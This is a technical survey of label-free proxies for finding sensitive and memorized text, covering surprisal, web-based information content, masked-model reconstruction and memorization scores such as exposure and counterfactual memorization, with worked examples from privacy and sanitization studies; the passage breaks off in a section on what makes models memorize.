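# Self-supervised proxies for sensitive and memorized content

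## What the proxies measure and what makes content sensitive

Sensitive content is content whose disclosure or use would harm someone or break a rule or norm. Language models learn from very large collections of text that contain some of it, such as medical notes, passwords and home addresses. Developers look for it before training to remove it, and auditors look for it afterwards in the text a model can reproduce.

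The obvious way to find sensitive content is to have people label sensitive passages and train a classifier on the labels. Other methods do without labels and use a number derived from a model or a corpus, such as how improbable a passage is, as a proxy for the judgement that the passage is sensitive. A proxy becomes an oversight signal when a developer, auditor or regulator bases a decision on it.

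### Why look without labels

Labelling personal information by hand is slow. For *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) hired twelve law students to mark it in 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The students spent about 800 hours, or 22 minutes per case, even though software had already marked many of the names, dates and numbers. At that pace, a million documents of similar length would take one person about 180 working years.

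Labelling also costs money, though cost is now a weaker argument against it. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, paid £2,031 to have 677 people rate how private 250 texts were. Thirteen language models rated the same texts for less than $20 in total.

Disagreement is harder to buy off. The law students had training and detailed guidelines, yet they agreed on only 67% of spans when they had to say whether a detail named the person directly, could do so in combination with others, or needed no masking. Corrected for chance, that is 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pilán and colleagues warn against treating all of this as error, because hiding any of several combinations of details may protect a person equally well. The raters of Meisenbacher and colleagues reached 0.39 on a comparable scale, and the 51 of them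 with doctorates only 0.22. (A doctorate does not make anyone an expert on privacy, but more schooling evidently did not bring people together.)

Language models agree with one another better on that rating task, at 0.84 among the commercial ones, but this does not hold for every task. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which studies AI agents, found that leading models disagreed substantially when judging privacy. Showing them human annotations for the same prompts brought their judgments closer together, so the improvement still depended on human labels.

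The main difficulty is that nobody can list everything to look for. US health privacy rules name 18 types of identifying information, and a program can search for those. But a person's build, job or political opinions can also identify them, and Pilán and colleagues call the possible types unbounded. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) gave each of ten synthetic programmers one harmless habit, such as adding unneeded parentheses, and spread it through that programmer's code. Such a habit can reveal who wrote a file, but no list would have anticipated it, and a tool that searches for names and phone numbers would miss it.

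### Probability, surprisal and perplexity

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

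Training such a model requires no annotators. The training program shows the model the beginning of a text, compares its prediction with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the model to make that token more probable. This is called self-supervised training because the correct answers come from the text itself. The proxies can also score content without labels for what is sensitive, but someone must still decide how high a score is too high. Tyagi and colleagues use a small labelled sample to choose that threshold.

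Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a token in its context:

$$S(t_n) = -\log_2 P(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, traces surprisal to Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory and adds that "surprise" here does not imply any feeling. Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/1024 carries 10 bits, because 1024 is 2^10. In the textbook example, "all" carries about 1.2 bits and "that" about 3.6. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which convert 10 bits into about 6.9 nats but don't change the ranking of tokens.

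Probabilities along a sequence multiply, so surprisals add. If three consecutive tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/1024, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 10 bits, for a total of 13 bits and an average of 4.33 per token. Perplexity expresses the same average in another form. The lecture slides *Natural Language Processing* (Singh, 2024) define it as the Nth root of the inverse probability of a text of N tokens. Here it is the cube root of 8,192, or 2 to the power 4.33, which is about 20. The model would have the same perplexity if it chose among about 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

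Averaging over a whole page can hide a secret, because one 10-bit token among a hundred easily predicted ones barely changes the page's perplexity. Tyagi and colleagues therefore average over short windows, often only four tokens long, and judge each window separately.

### Four families of proxy

Surprisal can serve as a proxy by itself. A model that did not train on the text scores each span, and spans above some threshold count as suspect. An older, related measure is information content, the negative logarithm of how often a term occurs in a large corpus, regardless of context. For example, "Tokyo" is a common word with low information content, but it has high surprisal after "The capital of France is".

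Reconstruction difficulty uses masked language models such as BERT, which learn to restore a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. The proxy hides a span, has the model fill the gap, and records how little probability the model gives the original text or how far its guess is from the original. The words after the gap can help a great deal. In "She flew to ___ and climbed the Eiffel Tower", a left-to-right model has to spread probability over many cities, whereas a masked model can also use the mention of the Eiffel Tower.

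A memorization score measures how much a model's fit to a text depends on having trained on that text. The cleanest form, counterfactual memorization, compares models that trained on the text with models that did not. Scores that need less compute replace the second group with another baseline, such as a single reference model that shows how predictable the text is anyway, or a matched control, a text of the same kind that the model cannot have trained on. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that most scores in the literature share this core and differ mainly in the baseline. Applying a threshold to such a score turns it into membership inference, the attempt to decide from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data.

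In an extraction test, a tester prompts the model and checks whether it reproduces a training text. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey, distinguishes several versions. Text is "discoverably" memorized if the model continues it correctly when given its true beginning, so the tester needs the training data. It is "extractable" if someone without the training data could construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. Tests also differ in whether they require an exact copy or accept a near match, and in whether they use one answer or sample many times to estimate the probability that at least one contains the text.

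### One patient code, two readings

An invented hospital note reads, "Cardiology, 14 March, bed 6. Patient QMLT-3816 came in with chest pain." The patient code has four random letters and four random digits, so there are about 4.6 billion possible codes.

An outside model that was not trained on the hospital's files could do no better than spread its probability evenly over all the combinations, even if it had the format of the codes exactly right. The true code would then have a surprisal of about 32 bits, far more than the words "with chest pain", so a filter that looks for high surprisal will catch the code. In this case, high surprisal suggests a rare and perhaps private detail.

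The filter would also flag unusual text that isn't sensitive, such as a typing error, a line of Latin or the serial number of a printer. It can also miss sensitive content. In distinguishing private content from sensitive content, Tyagi and colleagues note that an email address that appears in public datasets may be sensitive, but the outside model may have learned it already, in which case the filter would not flag it.

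Now suppose the hospital trains its own model on the notes, including this one. An auditor gives the trained model the text up to the word "Patient" and measures the surprisal of the code again. It has dropped to 3 bits, a probability of 1 in 8, which is some 570 million times the probability of guessing the code. The model probably stored the code during training, so in this test low surprisal is the worrying sign.

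The second reading works only for details that nobody could guess. "Pain" after "chest" has low surprisal under almost any model, so its low surprisal isn't evidence of memorization. The code must also be absent from the prompt, or the model may be copying it. In their tests on student essays, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues guard against this by starting the context after the last earlier appearance of any name or number that occurs more than once.

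| | Model before or without the note | Model after training on the note |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the code | about 32 bits | 3 bits |
| Usual inference | rare, perhaps private | memorized |
| Common false alarm | typing errors, foreign words, serial numbers | text that is easy to predict anyway |

The definition of the proxy therefore includes the model that does the scoring. If the hospital filtered with its own trained model, the code would score 3 bits and pass as ordinary text, and the filter would miss the details the model had memorized best. For this reason, Tyagi and colleagues recommend a public reference model that was not trained on the private material.

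### Identifying, confidential, memorized, harmful

The code in that note is only part of the secret. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested a similar situation. They attached a made-up patient identifier to each of a set of real diagnostic cases, trained models to give the diagnosis, and then asked for the diagnosis from the identifier alone. The identifier is rare but contains no health information, and the diagnosis, which does, may be a common word. Revealing the link between the two could hurt the patient, but a proxy that scores spans one at a time may flag only the identifier.

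A detail is identifying if it helps establish who a text is about. Direct identifiers, such as a full name or a phone number, are enough on their own, while quasi-identifiers identify someone only in combination. Even very ordinary details can be quasi-identifiers. Pilán and colleagues cite an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together single out 63% to 87% of the US population. In the court judgments they studied, 4.4% of the marked details were direct identifiers and 63.4% were quasi-identifiers.

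Confidential details are those that could harm a person or expose them to discrimination if revealed, such as a diagnosis, a religious belief or a sexual orientation. These details, which the students marked separately, made up just 3.4% of the total. They overlap less with quasi-identifiers than one might expect, because outsiders already know quasi-identifiers or can look them up, but usually don't know confidential details. Confidential facts can leak even when nobody is identified. For example, if every applicant of one nationality in a set of anonymous judgments received the same verdict, anyone who knows that a particular person of that nationality is in the set also knows that person's verdict.

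Whether a text is memorized depends on the model as well as the text. The patient code identifies a patient even if no model has stored it. Much memorized text is harmless, such as the opening of the Declaration of Independence.

Harm depends on consequences, and none of the other three properties determines it. A leaked password to a company server can do great damage even though it doesn't name anyone or describe their health or beliefs. The diagnosis in the note does no harm when the cardiologist reads it but may do a lot when an employer does. This difference is the starting point of contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information violates privacy when it goes against the norms of the setting the information came from.

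People who rate privacy mix these properties. In the survey by Meisenbacher and colleagues, some participants said they looked for names and places, while others went by topic and rated anything about mental health as private. One "always chose harmless" when the writer could not be identified, whatever the text revealed, and another judged by how embarrassed the writer would be. The rating scale combined identifiers and sensitive information, so part of the low agreement may come from participants judging different properties.

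### Precision, recall and the false-positive rate

Researchers check a proxy by comparing the spans it flags with spans that people have labelled as targets. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of targets that the proxy flags. Precision is the share of flagged spans that are targets. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless spans that the proxy flags.

Suppose a file contains 10,000 spans, of which 100 are sensitive. A filter flags 90 of the sensitive spans and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is only 5%, but its precision is 90 out of 585, or about 15%, so roughly six of every seven alarms are false. Precision is low because sensitive spans are rare, so even a small percentage of the harmless spans can outnumber them.

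The choice of measure can therefore change how well a filter appears to perform. Pilán and colleagues use recall to measure protection and precision to measure how much useful text survives. Tyagi and colleagues also use recall for protection when they clean datasets, but they measure usefulness as one minus the false-positive rate. The same hypothetical filter scores 15% for usefulness by precision and 95% by one minus the false-positive rate.

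All these figures were calculated at one threshold and would change at another. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC does not depend on how rare the targets are, it can be high even when precision is as poor as it was above.

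Recall also depends on what one counts. If a document mentions a name four times and the filter masks three of those mentions, recall by mention is 75%, but a reader can still see the name. Pilán and colleagues count a name or other detail as protected only when every mention of it is masked, so by their measure, recall for this name is zero.

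## The case that surprising text is sensitive text

Details that identify or expose a person are specific, and therefore rare. Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits of information, because 2^33 is roughly 8.6 billion. A trait that half of all people share supplies 1 bit, and a trait that one person in a thousand has supplies about 10. Four independent one-in-a-thousand traits therefore usually leave a single candidate, even if none of them is a name.

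Passwords and access keys are surprising by design. A password protects an account only while attackers can't guess it, so a good one has high surprisal for anyone who doesn't know it.

The argument has a gap, because a trait can be rare among people without being rare in text. No table lists how many people have each trait, so developers measure rarity in text instead, using word counts or a language model. They assume that the two kinds of rarity mostly coincide. If so, developers can use one number to find a surname, a rare disease and an odd job title without listing them first.

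### Counting web pages

Sánchez, Batet and Viejo (2012) built a detector on this idea in *Detecting Sensitive Information from Textual Documents*. Other general-purpose tools of the time looked for named entities (the names of people, places and organizations) and treated them all as sensitive. Sánchez and his co-authors objected that such tools remove harmless names, such as those of continents, and miss rare diseases and unusual jobs, which aren't names. They proposed calling a term sensitive if it reveals too much information, whatever its type.

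Their program first splits a text into sentences and words, tags each word's part of speech, and groups the words into noun phrases such as "pancreatic cancer". It then drops stop words like "an" and "the". Bing found "oncologist" on 5.87 million pages but "an oncologist" on only 654,000, so keeping the article would have added about 3 bits without changing the meaning.

Next, the program asks Bing how many web pages contain each phrase, divides by the roughly 3.5 billion pages that Bing indexed at the time, and turns the result into information content:

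$$IC_{web}(t) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{pages containing } t}{\text{all indexed pages}}$$

Finally, it flags every phrase whose score reaches a threshold, β. The user sets β by naming the most general fact that should stay hidden. To hide that somebody has cancer, the user sets β to the information content of "cancer", which is 2.7 bits because the word appeared on 536 million pages.

The worked example is a short note about Peter Greenow, from Syracuse in the United States. He has pancreatic cancer, and an oncologist at the Community General Hospital has treated him for it.

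| Phrase | Pages in Bing | Information content (bits) | Flagged at β = 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Greenow | 21 | 27.3 | yes |
| Community General Hospital | 146,000 | 14.5 | yes |
| pancreatic cancer | 6.55 million | 9.1 | yes |
| oncologist | 7.2 million | 8.9 | yes |
| Syracuse | 68 million | 5.7 | yes |
| treatment | 616 million | 2.5 | no |
| condition | 702 million | 2.3 | no |
| United States | 1.3 billion | 1.4 | no |

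Without the flagged phrases, a reader learns only that someone in the United States was treated for a condition. A tool that removes named entities would delete "United States" but leave "pancreatic cancer" and "oncologist".

The program comes within 0.2 bits of flagging "treatment". Its threshold is also very low. A score of 2.7 bits corresponds to about 15% of all web pages, so the program flags any noun phrase that appears on fewer pages than that. In an ordinary letter, it would probably flag "bicycle" and "invoice" too.

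Sending every phrase of a confidential document to a search engine also reveals those phrases to the search provider. Sánchez and colleagues suggest downloading a search database and counting the phrases offline.

### Six biographies

To test the method, Sánchez and colleagues took the Wikipedia biographies of six actors: Sylvester Stallone, Arnold Schwarzenegger, Audrey Hepburn, Antonio Banderas, Javier Bardem and Jordi Mollà. Two human experts agreed on which terms had to be removed to hide that these people were actors. The program used the information content of "actor" as its threshold. The researchers compared it with the Stanford Named Entity Recognizer, a standard tool trained on labelled text.

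The information-content method found between 93% and 100% of the terms the experts chose, while the named-entity tool found between 33% and 59%. The tool missed "Rocky" in Stallone's biography and "Governator" in Schwarzenegger's, either of which immediately identifies the actor. It did worst on Bardem's biography, which contains many Spanish film titles that a tool trained on English could not recognize. The information-content method uses page counts, which don't depend on training examples, so it gives an unfamiliar title a high score.

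Precision was less impressive, at 72% to 100%, and for four of the six actors it was lower than the named-entity tool's. Many false alarms came from long, complex phrases, because a search engine looks for the exact wording and almost any sequence of five or six words is rare. A phrase like "mostly happy suburban childhood" might appear on a handful of pages, even though millions of people had one. The score therefore reflects unusual wording as well as specific meaning. Sánchez and his co-authors planned to search for several wordings of the same idea and add up the counts. That would help with synonyms, but probably less with phrases nobody else has written.

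A privacy filter should have high recall, and this is good evidence that names are only part of the problem. The precision figures deserve more caution, because a film star's biography consists largely of details that help identify the star. A program that flags nearly everything in it will still be right most of the time, but its precision would be much lower in a text where few phrases are sensitive.

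### Information about a named secret

A phrase can be rare and have nothing to do with what the owner of a document wants to hide. Sánchez and Batet (2014), in *C-sanitized*, therefore stopped asking how much information a term carries in total and asked how much it carries about a particular secret, *c*. They measure this with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two terms appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

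$$PMI(c;t) = \log \frac{p(c,t)}{p(c)\,p(t)}$$

Suppose a disease appears on one web page in 1,000, but on half of the pages that mention a certain drug. The disease is then 500 times as common on those pages as on the web in general, so the drug reveals about 9 bits about it. If every page that mentioned the drug also mentioned the disease, the drug would reveal about 10 bits. That is the maximum, because it is the disease's whole information content, and naming the drug would then reveal as much about the disease as naming the disease itself.

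The formal criterion uses this maximum. A document is (α, *C*)-sanitized if, for every secret *c* in a list *C*, it contains no term *t* for which

$$PMI(c;t) \geq \frac{IC(c)}{\alpha}$$

and no group of terms that together reach the same limit. The number α is at least 1, and higher values make the filter stricter. A little algebra turns the rule into something easier to picture: the filter removes a term if the share of its pages that mention the secret is at least $p(c)^{1-1/\alpha}$. For the disease on one page in 1,000, that share is 100% when α is 1, 10% when α is 1.5, and about 3% when α is 2.

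The rule for groups exists because terms that reveal little individually can reveal more together. For example, "immune system", "sexual transmission" and "influenza-like disease" together suggest AIDS. But checking every combination of terms in a document takes far too long, so the program that Sánchez and Batet tested checked terms one at a time and used a higher α to compensate.

They ran the program on Wikipedia articles about HIV, sexually transmitted diseases, Los Angeles, New York, homosexuality and Catholicism, and tried to remove every hint of each article's subject. One human expert did the same by hand. With α at 1, the program found only 4% to 17% of the terms the expert had removed. Hardly any terms appear only alongside the secret, and the expert also removed terms that merely made the secret likely. Synonyms also lowered recall, because a page may discuss a disease under another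 name. With α at 2, recall rose to 80–100%, while precision fell to 57–88%.

Replacing a risky term with a broader one, such as "disease" for "AIDS", preserves much of the information that deleting it would lose. In the HIV article at α = 2, deletion preserved 18% of the document's total information content and replacement preserved 61%.

This brings back some of the human input that the page-count method had tried to avoid. Someone has to name the secret and choose α, whose best value varied between articles. This is still much less work than labelling documents, because privacy laws already name many of the secrets, such as HIV status, religion and sexual orientation, and the program does the harder work of finding the drugs, symptoms and places that point to them. But the program doesn't look for clues to a secret that nobody has named, so it can't help with an unlisted password or a habit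 that nobody has noticed. The 2012 method also needed a person to choose β, but a careless choice there only made the filter too strict or too loose.

*Toward sensitive document release with privacy guarantees* (Sánchez and Batet, 2017) replaces α with words, because few people can say what α = 1.5 means for a medical record. The user names a secret, such as AIDS, and a broader term for it, such as "chronic disorder". No remaining term may then reveal more about AIDS than the information content of "chronic disorder".

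Scoring terms by their rarity only works if broad terms score lower than specific ones, and raw page counts don't guarantee that. A Google search for "HIV" returned 55 million results, while "microorganism" returned about 1.5 million, because people who write about HIV rarely add that it is a microorganism. By these counts, the broader term carries about 5 bits more information than the specific one. A filter that removes any term revealing more about HIV than the information content of "microorganism" would then remove nothing, since no term can reveal more about HIV than HIV's own information content. Sánchez and Batet propose a way of counting that is meant to keep the scores of broad terms below those of the specific terms they cover. The example is still a warning about the whole approach, because a word can be rare in text when it is too general to mention.

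### Restoring hidden words

Page counts give "cancer" the same score in every document. Reconstruction difficulty, which scores how hard a hidden word is to restore, takes the surrounding text into account. Pilán and colleagues calculate it with BERT:

$$IC(t,d) = -\log \mathrm{BERT}(d)[i,t]$$

Here, BERT(*d*)[*i*,*t*] is the probability that BERT gives to the original token *t* at position *i* of document *d*.

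The result depends on how much of the document BERT is given. Pilán and colleagues blank out all the masked tokens at once, which suits a document that is about to be released in that form. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) hides one span at a time, on the grounds that BERT needs the other words to make a sensible guess. The paper gives a span of several tokens the score of its least predictable token. If the three words of a hospital's name have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/512, the span scores 9 bits, whereas an average would give 4 and make the name look fairly ordinary. The paper then divides each span's score by the document's total to make documents of different lengths easier to compare.

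In the note about Peter Greenow, the words "pancreatic cancer" have an information content of 9.1 bits wherever they appear. But with "oncologist" still visible, a model can easily predict that the hidden illness is some kind of cancer, so "cancer" gets a low reconstruction score. A filter that removes only words that are hard to reconstruct might leave the diagnosis in.

A defender of the method could reasonably reply that if a model can guess the diagnosis from the rest of the note, a reader can too, so hiding the word would protect nobody. On this view, the filter should look for the words that give the diagnosis away. One of the five risk indicators compared in *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023) does roughly this by masking one span and measuring how much the model's probability for another span changes.

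Pilán and colleagues used reconstruction difficulty to measure what a reader loses when a filter masks a word, not to find sensitive text. They assumed that hard-to-guess words carry most of a document's content. By this measure, a filter that removes the hardest-to-guess words first will also remove the most useful ones first.

### Hiding words until a model loses the person

In *Unsupervised Text Deidentification*, Morris, Chiu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to identify whom a text is about, then hid words until it no longer could. This method targets anonymity directly instead of scoring how unusual each word is.

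The data were Wikipedia biographies, each with an introductory text and an "infobox", a table of facts such as birth date and occupation, used as the person's profile. One neural network turns the text into a list of numbers and another does the same for the profile. The closer the two lists match, the higher the probability the model assigns to that person. The model was trained on 582,659 pairs of texts and profiles, with a random share of the words hidden each time to prepare it for text with missing words. In the tests, its task was to pick the right person from 728,321 profiles.

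The aim is to hide as few words as possible while keeping the true person, *ŷ*, out of the model's *K* best guesses:

$$\min_{z} |z| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{y} \notin \operatorname*{top\text{-}K}_{y}\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

In this formula, *x* is the text, *z* marks the hidden words and |*z*| is their number. Trying every possible set of words is infeasible, so the program tries hiding each remaining word in turn, hides the one that lowers the true person's probability most, and repeats this until the person drops out of the top *K*. The idea comes from K-anonymity, a standard that requires each person in a dataset to be indistinguishable from a certain number of others.

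Nobody labelled any words as sensitive, and a list of types of sensitive words would have missed much of what identified people. After a program removed every named entity, at least one of the test models could still identify 80% of the people. After it removed every word that also appeared in the person's profile, the models still identified 32%.

Morris and colleagues also compared their method with hiding the rarest words first, which is close to the page-count method. A stronger version first hid all words that appeared in the profile, then the rarest remaining words. The table gives the percentage of words that each method had to hide.

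| People still identifiable | Rarest words first | Profile words, then rarest | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 25% | 58.5% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| under 5% | 71.4% | 67.3% | 35.9% |
| under 1% | 82.2% | 74.7% | 43.5% |

Hiding rare words eventually works, but it takes about twice as many hidden words. Many rare words reveal little about who someone is, while some very common words reveal a lot. In the biography of Madoko Hisagae, a fencer, the program hid "She" and "women's", after which the model guessed a male Olympic fencer. In another text, it hid both "American" and the "an" before it, because "an" limits which nationalities can follow.

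This counts against using the rarity of single words as a sign of sensitivity, but it fits the argument about bits quite well. Picking one profile out of 728,321 takes about 19.5 bits. A word's contribution depends on how many candidates it rules out, so "she" supplies roughly one bit even though it is common.

The method requires someone to build profiles containing as much personal information as possible about everyone who might appear in the texts, and the program can only protect against clues that relate to those profiles. Morris and colleagues think this is feasible in medicine, where hospitals already hold such records, but not everywhere. The method also protects only identity, so a diagnosis stays in the text if it doesn't help to pick out the patient.

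The protection is also incomplete. When the program stopped as soon as its own model's first guess was wrong, a second model with a different design still identified 60.5% of the people. The number of blanks can also reveal information. If a text says someone played ice hockey for a team and leaves three blanks for its name, only 11 of the 32 teams in the National Hockey League fit. However, in preliminary trials human readers could hardly identify anyone even when few words were missing, so it is harder to prevent these models from identifying people than to prevent a casual reader from doing so.

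### Recent filters

Two recent methods use information content or surprisal to decide which parts of a text need the most protection. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (Meisenbacher, Lee and Matthes, 2025) uses information content in differentially private rewriting, which adds random noise to a text so that readers can't be sure what the original said. A "privacy budget" limits how much the result may reveal, and a smaller budget means more noise. The usual practice is to divide a document's budget equally among its words. This method instead gives less of it to words that seem sensitive, based on the average of five scores: information content, part of speech, whether the word belongs to a named entity, and two measures of how much it contributes to the meaning of the text.

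This was tested on Yelp reviews by ten users. An attacker model trained on rewritten reviews predicted who wrote each one. It was right 96% of the time on the original reviews. After the reviews were rewritten with DP-BART at the largest privacy budget, the attacker was right 68% of the time when the budget was split equally and 39% when it was split unevenly. With another tool, which changes text word by word, the uneven split lowered the attacker's accuracy at one budget and raised it very slightly at two.

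The uneven rewriting that produced the large gain apparently also removed the opinions from the reviews, along with clues to who wrote them. A second model, which had to tell positive reviews from negative ones, scored 93.5% on the rewritten reviews. It would have got the same score by calling every review positive, because 1,618 of the 1,730 test reviews were positive.

The comparison provides little evidence about information content, which was only one of five scores. Information content was also calculated differently than in the page-count method. The program looks words up in fixed collections of text and gives the lowest possible score to any word it can't find. It would therefore treat an unusual surname as uninformative, while Sánchez and colleagues would give it the highest score. The named-entity score would have to catch the surname instead.

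Surprise Masking, the method of Tyagi and colleagues, uses only surprisal, averaged over short windows. The version for private values in code masks a token only if average surprisal is above the threshold in all four of the four-token windows that contain it. It then masks exact repeats of the masked span elsewhere in the same person's files.

With masking here, the model still reads the masked tokens during training but is not trained to predict them. Masking a harmless line by accident therefore does less harm than deleting it, because the line can still help the model understand the next one.

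For the main test, the researchers planted 100 invented usernames, folder paths, account numbers and recovery codes in training data for a coding model, each in 100 different examples. They then gave the trained model roughly the first three quarters of each value and 128 attempts to complete the rest, accepting near matches. Without masking, the model completed 66% of the values. With the strictest surprisal threshold, it completed 2%, and its coding performance did not decline. When the researchers masked the same number of tokens at random, it still completed between 66% and 80%. Removing every example with a suspicious token also reduced completions to 2%, but it cut the share of coding tasks the model could solve from 61% to 28%.

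Tyagi and colleagues also offer a small proof of why this should work. If a span passes the filter, each window in it has an average surprisal below the threshold, so the whole span can't be very improbable. With windows of *n* tokens and a threshold of τ, measured in natural units, a span of *m* tokens that passes must have a probability of at least

$$\exp\left(-n\tau\lceil m/n\rceil\right)$$

under the reference model. Take four-token windows and a threshold equal to 3 bits per token. An eight-token span that gets through has a surprisal of at most 24 bits, so the reference model would produce it about once in 17 million tries or more often. Anyone with the public model could in principle have generated it without seeing the private data. This is probably the best theoretical argument for the view, although it holds only for the simple version with one fixed threshold and no voting between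 windows. It also covers only what is hard to guess. A common diagnosis may pass the filter easily, and guessing that somebody might have diabetes is very different from reading that they do.

The method did less well when the task was to delete sensitive text from a dataset, where every wrongly removed character counts against it. On passwords and other credentials in real code, it had an AUROC of 0.90 but an F1 score of only 0.47. (F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high.) On PIIBench, which covers 82 types of personal information in ordinary text, its F1 was 0.28, compared with 0.79 for a classifier trained on human labels.

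Tyagi and colleagues measured how well surprisal separated wanted from unwanted text in eleven settings. The AUROC was 0.88 for private values planted in code and 0.66 for PIIBench. On RedacBench, where the task is to find statements that a written policy forbids disclosing, it was 0.53, barely better than chance. Code is regular, so a random key stands out. In ordinary prose, plenty of harmless text is as surprising as a secret, and a forbidden statement may consist entirely of common words.

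## The case that memorization scores find what needs protecting

Surprisal filters score text before training, when nobody knows which passages the model will retain. If a corpus contains a million unusual strings, a model trained on it may be able to repeat only a few thousand. Memorization scores are computed from the trained model, on the view that text is at risk when the model has learned it from one record rather than from a pattern that many records share.

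As with "chest pain" earlier, low surprisal alone can't show whether a model memorized a phrase or would have predicted it anyway. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), an early study of unintended memorization, gives an example: any decent English model assigns lower surprisal to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if its training data included the second phrase but not the first. An auditor therefore needs something to compare the model with.

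### One formula, many references

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues write most memorization scores as a single comparison:

$$\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{t \in J}\left[\log p_{\text{target}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here *J* is the set of tokens being scored, such as the digits of a phone number. The target is the model suspected of memorizing them, and the reference gives the probability those tokens should have without memorization.

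Suppose a hospital's model, the target, is given a patient's note up to the diagnosis, "multiple sclerosis". It assigns "multiple" a probability of 0.9, while the reference model assigns it 0.001. The difference in log probability is ln(0.9/0.001), or 6.8 nats. For "sclerosis", the target again assigns 0.9 but the reference assigns 0.85, so the difference is only 0.06 nats. The target gives both words the same probability, but only the first is evidence that it memorized the note. The diagnosis scores 3.4 nats, the average of the two differences.

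What counts as memorization depends on the reference. With a constant reference, the formula reduces to plain loss, which ranks texts by the target's surprisal alone, so "sclerosis" looks just as memorized as "multiple".

A general language model is a better reference because it discounts grammar, common phrases and general knowledge. But it doesn't discount what the target model learned from its task. If every discharge letter from a hospital ends with the same odd sentence, a model trained on some of those letters will predict it and a general model won't. The sentence will then look memorized even in letters the target model never trained on.

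Exposure, which *The Secret Sharer* introduced, uses decoys. The auditor replaces the secret with other values it could have had, ranks all the candidates by their probability under the target, and computes

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

where |*R*| is the number of candidates, including the true one. In one demonstration, the researchers planted the number 281265017 in the training data, and it came out as the least surprising candidate. If the candidates are all one billion nine-digit numbers, first place is worth about 30 bits and thousandth place about 20. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use at most 63 decoys of the same type, which caps exposure at 6 bits, so exposure values are comparable only when the decoys are. Decoys work best for random numbers. A patient called John Smith would rank high among decoy names under almost any model.

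Some scores, such as loss++, compare each token's log-probability with the average under the target model's predictions at that position. Loss++ subtracts that average and divides by the spread. The score falls as the model approaches certainty, from about 0.33 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.1 at 0.99, so a perfectly memorized secret can look like text that is merely easy to predict. In one experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, 23.4% of unseen diagnoses outranked the median memorized one under loss++, compared with 1.1% under plain probability.

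For counterfactual memorization, where the reference is models that did not train on the text, the auditor trains many models on random subsets *S* of the data and calculates

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_S(x) \mid x \in S\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_S(x) \mid x \notin S\right]$$

Anything a model learns about *x* from the rest of the data, including the odd sentence at the end of the discharge letters, raises both terms and cancels out. This leaves only the effect of having *x* itself in the training data.

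Some studies replace log-probability with another measure of fit. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, trained ten classifiers in each of four languages on medical sentences and compared their losses on texts that were and weren't in their training data. Most scores were close to zero. In Spanish, more than 95% were below 0.02, while 5–8% of the English and Italian texts showed measurable memorization and a few French ones exceeded 0.15. This fits the idea that a minority of records carries most of the risk. However, the classifiers were trained to sort texts by length, so a high score doesn't mean that a classifier stored anything about a patient.

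### Splitting the data in half

Target Reference Advantage, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues proposed in September 2026, uses two models to approximate the counterfactual comparison. They split a dataset randomly in half and train one model on each half, with the same design and settings. Each model serves as the reference for the other's half. Both models can learn how people write addresses, but only one was trained on any particular address.

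When each text has an even chance of being in the training set, the score averaged over many random splits equals counterfactual memorization. A single split gives a noisy estimate of it. The expected score, averaged over all training tokens, also equals the generalization gap, which is the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on its training data.

The method assumes that each secret occurs in only one half. If a patient's phone number appears in records in both halves, both models can learn it, and it cancels out, as grammar does. A hospital would therefore need to split its records by patient, not by document.

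The researchers tested the score on three kinds of data. The first was student essays in which the curators had replaced names, email addresses and other personal details with invented ones of the same type. The second was synthetic dossiers on job applicants, each made up of several hundred words of emails, interview notes and forms. The model learned to copy out the applicant's email address, phone number and postal address from each dossier. The third was the set of clinical cases with made-up patient identifiers described earlier.

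The model could read the dossier during training. For the memorization test, the researchers removed it and left only the applicant's name and application number, so a model that had only learned to read dossiers would have nothing to copy.

They scored every secret by probability, loss++, exposure and Target Reference Advantage. For each score, they measured how well it distinguished secrets in the training data from secrets the model had never seen, using AUROC rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

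### What makes models memorize

Models memorized more the longer they trained. Developers usually stop when the loss on a validation set reaches its minimum, since further training makes the model worse on new text. At that point, in 35 configurations of the applicant task, secrets from the training data were on average 2.6 times as probable as unseen applicants' secrets. After further training, they were 112 times as probable.

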